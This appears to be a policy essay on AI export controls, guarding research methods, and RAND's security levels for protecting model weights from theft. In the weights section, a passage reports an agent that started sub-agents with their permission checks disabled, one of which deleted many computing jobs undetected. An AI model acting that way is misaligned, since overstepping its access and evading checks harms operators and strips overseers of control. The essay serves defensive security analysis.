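Allies lost access along with everyone else when Anthropic suspended both models. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that European politicians with views as different as those of Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders called for AI that Washington could not switch off. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked the government to lift the order, according to the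 German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, the more widely used model. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In his letter ending the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic also promised the government computing power for testing new models and earlier access to them.

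The order did very little to keep a capability from spreading. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that prompted it gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. According to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. The model must have been ready before then, but the timing helped Z.ai sell it. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

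The order did give the government leverage over Anthropic, but officials got something similar from OpenAI without an order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that they also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI did so, without withdrawing anything customers already relied on.

### Published weights

Export law depends on an exporter who applies for a licence and a recipient who can be checked. Published weights have no such recipient, because anyone can download them anonymously. American export law also generally exempts information that is already public. Khawam therefore argues that, after publication, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

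*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the Diffusion Framework's exemption for open weights meant the framework did not cover most open models. A law could instead require a licence before publication, but the developer would then have to check every user, which Just Security argues would destroy the core of open access. American courts might also treat the weights as protected speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers this question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

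A licence would not bind Chinese publishers. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open models would probably send their users to Chinese ones without slowing China. That seems right for models below the danger limit, but if a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, it matters less whose model people would use instead, as long as no equally dangerous one is available.

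Chip controls still matter after a model's weights are published, because running the model takes hardware. Holding Kimi K3's weights, for example, takes at least 35 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Chip controls can limit how widely a rival state uses such a model, or how much further it trains it. They will not stop a criminal group from renting the five servers it needs under a false name. Checks by cloud companies on their customers would help more against such a group than export licences, though even those checks would not prevent the misuse of smaller models.

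### Objections to the controls

Chip controls cost American companies sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 for H20 chips and orders it could no longer use, and expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter. The long-term cost is smaller than these losses suggest when chips are scarce, as they are now, because Nvidia can sell most of what China does not buy to other customers. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had made it for China. Designing a chip to fall just below a threshold is therefore risky for the seller, and the government could reduce that risk by saying how long the threshold will last.

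A more serious objection is that the controls push China to become self-sufficient. Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have good reason to buy from Huawei, whose revenue then pays for better chips. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing plan. Selling China more chips would slow that plan somewhat, but would immediately give Chinese developers more computing power. The better choice depends on when the most dangerous capabilities arrive. If they are a few years away, limiting China's chip supply now is more important than preventing Huawei from growing stronger later, but if they are 15 years away, the controls may no longer work by the time they are needed.

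Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further, calling for an end to export controls that miss their aims and do serious harm. The June order fits that description quite well. The argument is less convincing for chipmaking equipment, since China still had no replacement for ASML's best machines years after losing access to them.

The damage to alliances is harder to answer. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order showed the risk of depending on American models is no longer just theoretical. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in reserve. If many countries started using those open models, dangerous ones would be harder to restrict. The November rule could also cause resentment in Singapore and Brazil, where companies now need licences for chips that American-owned competitors can buy without them.

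Washington could avoid some of this by agreeing with allies in advance on which of their hospitals, banks and security agencies would keep access in an emergency. In June it had no such list, and the first exemptions took two weeks.

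## Keeping research methods from spreading

Chip controls limit a rival's computing power, but the capability it gets from that power depends on its research methods. Methods are harder to guard than chips or weights. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and a developer can keep them on a few protected servers and watch for large transfers. A research method may be short enough to explain in one conversation. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought some might be succeeding.

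### What counts as an insight and how it leaks

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank RAND, is the most detailed study of the problem. It defines an insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. An insight may concern training (such as the transformer or a better way to clean data), post-training (such as learning from human feedback), or running a finished model more cheaply or effectively. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

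An insight is harder to protect if it is short, if many employees need it, if it exists in many places, or if outsiders can infer it from the product. Valuable insights aren't necessarily easier to protect. For example, the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

The study lists 44 ways to steal or leak an insight, of which 38 also apply to weights. The other six include former employees, hidden microphones, someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder, and elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly technical conversation towards a secret. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about human sources. They also thought even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit former employees or exposed passwords. An AI coding assistant that has read all of a company's code may also reproduce parts of it for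 someone who isn't allowed to see them.

### What a stolen method is worth

A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, although it is not itself a working model. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply the method could still sell it to a better-equipped buyer.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much damage particular thefts would do, but Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) offer a rough guide in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared the benchmark scores of 809 models with the models' training compute, release dates and developers. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. These differences between developers also reflect good data and distillation from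 stronger models, so they probably overstate the value of secret methods.

The results are evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim that research secrets would soon be worth more than a far larger computing cluster, at least for models released up to March 2025. They also suggest that secrecy does more to slow the spread of a fixed capability than to keep a well-equipped rival off the frontier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods for post-training and for running models, because a small team can cheaply apply them to a model it has downloaded. Keeping these methods secret would still only slow the spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers will eventually catch up as long as some progress remains shared.

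### Choosing which findings to protect

A developer that treats everything as secret will slow all its research and teach its staff to ignore the rules. It should protect findings that bring a large gain, work across many models, leave no visible trace in the product and are unlikely to occur to rivals soon. Records of failed experiments can also qualify, since a competitor could learn from them what not to try. Sorting findings this way takes senior researchers' time, and they will sometimes misjudge what a finding is worth.

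Deciding what to publish is hardest for safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that publishing all of it at once would help less careful companies catch up, but also that companies have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. A developer could publish the safety result and withhold only the details that would make a model more capable.

### Limiting who knows

As with the LLaMA weights, each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 1% chance of passing on a secret in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 98% with 400 people and 33% with 40. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their recommendations on compartments, which are groups of people cleared to know about one project but not others. They set out five levels of protection, each including the measures from the levels below it.

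| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur with up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection on important devices | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need the work, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| 3 | Criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
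| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work | Changes how the company works |
| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operation, up to $1 billion | Government-style clearance, no one in two top compartments, possibly housing on site | Security comes before research |

OpenAI already uses a version of this, which it calls "information tenting". During development of o1, its first reasoning model, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who had clearance, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, in City AM, reported that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Isolating computers is also expensive. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that tighter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was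 trying to contain its own models, but levels 4 and 5 would require similar isolation.

The highest level is poorly suited to AI research because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify such drawbacks, and only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research. The first two levels are cheap enough for any developer to adopt now. A developer that may need the upper levels has to plan the buildings and staff checks years ahead.

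### Delaying publication

Leading companies became much more secretive after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some asked staff to stop publishing altogether, as Semafor reported. Google DeepMind chose a middle course, introducing a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Such an embargo delays a method's spread by at most six months, and by less if the method leaks or a rival finds it first.

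Secrecy may also put off recruits. The data company Zeki found that in mid-2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in mid-2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have contributed. DeepMind staff also blamed low morale, better pay elsewhere and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each departure in 2025, despite its tenting. Secrecy probably does the most harm to a laboratory that attracted its staff by promising them open research.

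Restricting publication can also harm people outside the company. DeepMind's review reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the whole industry was withholding key information. Delaying a paper on a training technique does the public little harm, but when a paper on a product's flaws is delayed, customers and regulators have to rely on what the company tells them. A different team should therefore review papers on product flaws, under rules that favour release.

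### When researchers leave

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. One of them, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer and co-led Google's Gemini models, joined OpenAI in June.

A company can sue someone who takes files, and prosecutors can bring charges. In 2025 the US Justice Department published an indictment of a Chinese national accused of uploading an American technology company's proprietary information before leaving to start a business. Methods that a researcher remembers are harder to protect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. A former employee may also not realise that a familiar way of working is a secret.

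Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements for each compartment and exit procedures that make clear what departing staff may not share. These are cheap, but they depend on people being honest and remembering what they may not share. Contracts that bar people from joining a competitor would be stronger, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, enforces almost none of them. A developer could instead pay departing researchers to take several months off, so that their knowledge is older when they start their next job. That would be expensive, and candidates might prefer an employer without such a rule.

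When a researcher moves from one American company to another, the move does not directly help a foreign state or a criminal, but it gives thieves another company to steal the method from. Restricting who may be hired would risk losing many of the best researchers. Nearly half of the top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

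### What a government could check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 measures countries could use to check compliance with an agreement to halt certain AI research. Several could also help a government that only wanted to keep methods secret. Officials could review papers before publication, place auditors inside companies, reward whistleblowers, and have an AI system screen code and experiment records for suspected violations. American law already goes further for nuclear weapons, treating design information as classified from the moment it exists.

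Inspectors could also review the code for large training runs and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might develop an idea on hidden chips, but it would risk discovery when it tried to use that idea on a large, monitored cluster.

The early experiments are much harder to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that half could have been developed on eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Larger tests are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale.

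These checks test whether people are following the rules, but they cannot rule out that a foreign intelligence service has already learned a secret. Scher doubts that company security would keep even model weights from well-resourced states, and adds that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to secure. Protecting secrets may still be useful after a state has stolen some, because the stolen ones may become outdated and the state may keep them from everyone else. Safeguards need to cover inspectors too, since anyone who can read a company's code can leak it.

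### How long a secret lasts

Good security does not stop a rival from inventing the same method independently. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 features of AI models that different groups invented independently at least three times. It counts five groups that invented attention mechanisms, or four under a stricter test that excludes shared authors. The count shows that rediscovery is common, but it does not measure how quickly a direct competitor would rediscover a method, because the groups worked on different applications.

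*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) seems to show that independent rediscovery is less common in AI than in physics. It found simultaneous discoveries to be about ten times rarer among papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It suggests that AI researchers share drafts so quickly that a second group cites the first instead of finishing its own version. If that is right, rediscovery will become more common as companies publish less.

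Tenting protected OpenAI's work on reasoning models during development, but the release of a preview of o1 in September 2024 showed everyone that the approach worked. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek matched it with its own reasoning model, R1. If DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, as American agencies allege, its work was only partly independent.

Some secrets last much longer. An earlier RAND study found that software flaws known only to those who exploit them stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. But few people are looking for any particular flaw, while every frontier developer is looking for better ways to train models.

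A simple formula combines leaks with rediscovery. Suppose n rivals are working on a problem and each would need a years on average to solve it. Suppose also that m people know the answer, and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year. If these events are independent and equally likely at any time, the secret lasts on average about

L = 1 / (n/a + m × p)

years. The table assumes five rivals and a 1% yearly chance of a leak per person.

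| People who know | Each rival would need 2 years | Each rival would need 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 40 | 4.1 months | 18 months |
| 40, with no leaks | 4.8 months | 48 months |

Once only 40 people know, perfect security adds less than a month for the easier idea and two and a half years for the harder one. The inputs are invented, and nobody has good measurements of them, but the pattern is a reason to spend the most on protecting ideas that rivals are unlikely to have.

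### What changes when AI does the research

On 23 July 2026, two teams posted solutions to the same open problem in quantum encryption, three hours and 18 minutes apart. *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* reports that both teams credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. According to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, the teams learned of each other only because a student at one university heard about his adviser's proof and received a draft from the other university on the same day. Researchers who put the same question to the same model may get the same idea, so their discoveries are no longer fully independent.

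Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. On 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones, and a week later OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it, at a cost of millions of dollars. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that news of related work by him and a colleague had reached OpenAI before it developed its proof, while OpenAI denies that their work influenced it (Scientific American, 2026). On either account, a rumour prompted the search, so a developer with a secret method may also need to hide that the method exists.

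Both cases come from mathematics, where checking a proof takes far less computing than testing a new way to train a frontier model. There is less evidence from AI research itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) mentions that a human researcher independently pursued and published an idea first proposed by The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine learning research.

AI-generated research probably shortens the life of secrets that rivals' models can find. If it cut the time each rival needed to find a secret from 20 years to two, a secret known to 40 people would last about four months instead of 18 months. The effect should be smaller for ideas that need large experiments, especially if chip controls limit a rival's computing power. A developer may also keep its lead for a while if its unreleased models can find things that public ones cannot. But anyone who steals the weights of such a model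 can use it to rediscover the methods that the developer kept secret.

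## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief with a copy of a model's weights can ignore most of the measures described so far. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) lists only two other things the thief needs: enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal.

Theft is also the quickest way to get an unreleased model. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models from the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects information online. A spy who copied such a model's weights would gain the same ability.

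### The RAND scale

Companies and officials usually describe the security of weights on a five-level scale from RAND's 2024 report. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers have already used most of these methods successfully against organisations, though not necessarily AI companies.

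The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Four cover breaking into computer systems: running unauthorised code, using other people's credentials, defeating access controls, and bypassing them, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. The other five are attacks specific to AI (including distillation), eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee.

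RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each security level would probably stop the matching class of attacker and includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Two-step login, access logs, software updates within weeks |
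| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, strong encryption in storage, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, narrow interfaces, approval by two people, staff screening |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
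| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of stored weights, which needs technology that did not exist in 2024 |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is large because states have tools that other attackers lack. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker. A state that has already built its tools needs few additional resources to reuse them. RAND estimates that the attackers SL4 should stop can each run more than 100 operations a year.

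Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of theft per attempt into a large yearly chance. In the earlier example of a state-backed company, the assumed 30% yearly chance of theft is equivalent to seven attempts with a 5% chance each. If better security cut the chance per attempt to 1%, the yearly chance would fall to about 7%. The chance of a theft before the company could afford to train its own model would fall from 53% to about 14%, and the company's average delay would rise from 18 months to 23.

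The evidence for the higher levels is weaker than for the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views of SL4 and SL5 differed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also offers its lists of measures as a guide, not a formal standard, so two competent reviewers could rate the same company differently.

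### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

Researchers who can copy a model freely will leave copies on many servers, and a thief has to reach only the least protected one. At SL3, a company keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines that do nothing else, and nobody can make another copy alone. RAND suggests allowing about 20 people to make copies. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with any access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

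Everyone else uses the model through software that does not let them read the weights. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code on a protected server that returns only a limited amount of data, or work in a sealed room on an isolated network.

The limits on outgoing data can be very effective. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of a model's full size or less, because compressed or partial copies may still be useful. A tenth of Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes is 280 gigabytes. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of the limits RAND suggests, a thief would need 80 years to copy that much off the server.

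Researchers would find 400 kilobytes an hour very restrictive, so RAND also describes a monthly allowance of one gigabyte for each of about 50 approved accounts. Removing 280 gigabytes would take 23 years through one account, but less than six months through all 50. The allowance therefore protects against one dishonest employee, but stopping someone who controls many accounts also requires monitoring. It also protects small models poorly. If a ten-gigabyte model became dangerous, someone could remove it through one account in ten months.

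At SL4, hardware enforces the limits on outgoing data across every connection, including those that serve customers. RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected site each year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For a model the size of K3, that is 140 gigabytes, or roughly 35 billion tokens of text. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 would have used up a year's allowance if the replies averaged about 230 tokens.

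A single site could not serve all of a popular model's customers under that output limit. The developer could spread customers over many sites, each with its own copy and limit, but would then have more sites to guard. Strict output limits are much easier to apply to a model that only the company's staff use. RAND wants more research on where to set the threshold, and its experts disagreed about whether such limits are useful at all.

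None of this prevents distillation, because customers can still collect the model's replies.

### Approval by two people and monitoring of insiders

At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to the code that handles the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve making a full copy. If each of 20 people has a 1% chance of helping a thief in a given year, and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one helps is about 18%. If a theft requires two of them, the chance that enough people help falls to 1.7%.

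That calculation holds only if people decide independently and read what they approve. Colleagues who trust each other may approve changes without reading them, and an intruder who has taken over two employees' computers can supply both approvals. SL4 therefore adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, which gives others time to notice it. The delay also slows honest engineers, especially when they need to fix something urgently.

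Companies can also look for warning signs among their staff. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, new screening every six months for those who can access the weights, and a simple way to report concerns. It cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. At SL4, staff with direct access would come under a programme like the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons.

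This kind of monitoring is likely to miss someone who behaves normally, such as an employee whose relatives a foreign government has threatened. It also reduces the privacy of everyone who has done nothing wrong.

AI agents need monitoring as well, because they often work with an employee's permissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee set to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because of the damage.

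Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. If the agents had copied files instead, they might have gone unnoticed for longer, unless limits on outgoing data had stopped them.

### Encryption while the model runs

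Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing, one of the main additions at SL4, removes most of this risk. The processor creates a key inside a sealed area and never releases it. Only code that the company has reviewed and signed in advance can run there, and it returns only the model's answer.

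With confidential computing, a company no longer has to trust as many people with its weights, and the cloud provider's administrators are among those it can exclude. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights. But in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against an attacker with physical access to the chip, so the data centre still needs guards and locked rooms. A mistake in the approved code could also expose the weights, so the company has to keep that code short enough to check thoroughly.

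### Independent attack testing

A company can learn how well its defences work by paying skilled outsiders to attack them. At SL3, RAND recommends giving the testers a large budget, the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials, so that they can also imitate a dishonest insider. At SL4, the testers also test the buildings' security and try to steal the weights, with help from people who have experience dealing with intelligence agencies.

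The testers also check whether a single failure would expose everything. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, and SL4 requires four. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, so testers attack each one separately and count any layer's failure as a failure of the whole system.

In early 2026, a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found several new weaknesses, as ai.rud.is notes, and Anthropic has repaired some of them. A foreign intelligence service could spend years on the same task and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. So although a successful test attack proves that a defence is weak, a failed one is only modest evidence that the defence would stop a state.

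### Where the companies stand in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its account (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If the rating is right, both companies can probably keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

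Two former American officials supported that conclusion. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to. She was one of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report, so her view is not entirely independent of the scale.

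Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models, which helps explain why companies have not adopted all of them.

Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because outsiders cannot see a company's secret protections or its hidden weaknesses.

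The objection matters much less for theft by states, because Anthropic has conceded that point. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August risk report, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so Anthropic may fall slightly short of SL3 by its own account, depending on what it means by "sophisticated".

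Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. It is well placed to judge its own defences, but it cannot inspect its competitors' systems, so its statement is weaker evidence about theirs.

The August report lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, physical security keys, a list of permitted software, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Most of these match RAND's recommendations for SL2 and SL3. But the public version hides caveats about six of the ten and does not identify which six. Publishing the caveats could help attackers, but without them outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work.

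Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. It also expects better protection against distillation and stricter checks on customers to make theft more attractive. A state that can no longer copy a model cheaply through its public service has more reason to steal the weights. Developers that adopt these measures without improving security could therefore delay the spread of capabilities by less than they expect.

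People with far fewer resources than a state have gained access to a restricted model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so the incident shows a weakness in access control rather than in weight security.

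The reported ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that publish their models, such as Z.ai and Moonshot, need to protect the weights only until release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, for example, so stealing it early would have given the thief little more than a two-week head start.

### Spies, leaks and known thefts

AI companies have begun to hire former intelligence staff, according to a *Financial Times* investigation from November summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen,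 who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

The companies are also separating their most sensitive work from the rest of the business. OpenAI's offices have restricted areas, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

RAND's recommendations for SL3 and above include experienced security staff. They know how intelligence services choose and approach targets, which most software engineers do not. But employing them does not show that a company has reached a given level, because managers can reject their advice when it would delay a product.

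Some of the threat comes through recruitment. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might put pressure on employees after they joined. A background check at hiring helps detect false identities, but only continued monitoring could detect pressure that begins later.

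The clearest losses of model weights so far came from people who had permission to hold them and did not need to break into the developer's systems. RAND counts one certain case, Meta's LLaMA, and arguably a second, an older model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked it.

In the best-known espionage case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, according to the US Justice Department. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. SL3 should stop insiders like Ding, but RAND designed SL3's measures to protect model weights, so they would not necessarily have protected those documents.

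Companies do not always disclose such incidents. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public. Constantin mentions more recent cases, including a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of the data company Palantir.

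It is unknown whether any state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. No theft has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the operations they knew of by the most capable states had never become public.

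The distillation campaigns are some evidence that Chinese companies do not have stolen Claude weights. If Alibaba or Moonshot had them, they would have had little reason to collect Claude's replies through thousands of fraudulent accounts. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for its own hacking operations and not share it with any company.

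## Why security against states takes years to build

At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still about two levels short of SL5. Some of what they lack is quick to add, such as a stricter rule on who may copy a file. The rest includes buildings that leak no radio signals, chips that no company yet sells, and staff who have passed thorough background investigations. Advocates of starting security first argue that nobody could supply those things quickly.

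### The argument for an early start

Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim made an early version of this argument in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022). Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team at the time, and Heim studied AI governance. They wrote that security "is not a feature that's easy to tack on later", mainly because AI systems are so complicated. Training a model involves laptops, cloud servers, data pipelines and outside software, and the core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code. An attacker needs a weakness in only one of these parts. Ladish and Heim also noted that some good protections, such as up-to-date software and strong login checks, are easy to adopt, so their warning applies to the remaining protections.

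Shortly before the second Trump administration took office, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, argued in *Why Security Comes First* that secure chips, data centres and security clearances take longer to arrange than the time between generations of AI models. A reasonably safe model can help make its successor safer, because that is mostly a matter of software and research, but many parts of security also involve physical work, which is harder to speed up.

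The gap between generations has since shortened, with only nine weeks between Claude Mythos Preview and a stronger model. But a secure data centre only has to be ready before the first model that needs it, which may be several generations away. Brundage's comparison is a good reason to start building before a dangerous model exists, but it does not show how long before.

The "years away" estimate comes from Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which IFP published in 2025. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state's most determined operations. He proposed a two- to three-year national programme to build a capacity in advance that the country would switch on only if needed.

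These estimates are less independent than they look, because Brundage and Ladish both drew on RAND. Brundage relied on RAND's experts for the claim that companies were years from adequate security. Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), relied on an interim version of the same RAND study for the suggestion that some of the necessary research might take five years. Records of how long similar buildings, chips and background checks have taken are a better test.

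### What the SL5 Standard asks for

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of security measures that take a long time to build. Thiergart's task force published this preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026, when the task force had about 100 people working on the technical side. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

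The draft covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead and leaves most others to existing government rules for secret data. It does not estimate how long each measure takes.

The assumed attacker is a state with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. It can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using access built up over decades. It can also try several methods at once, for example by placing an employee in the company while tampering with equipment on its way there.

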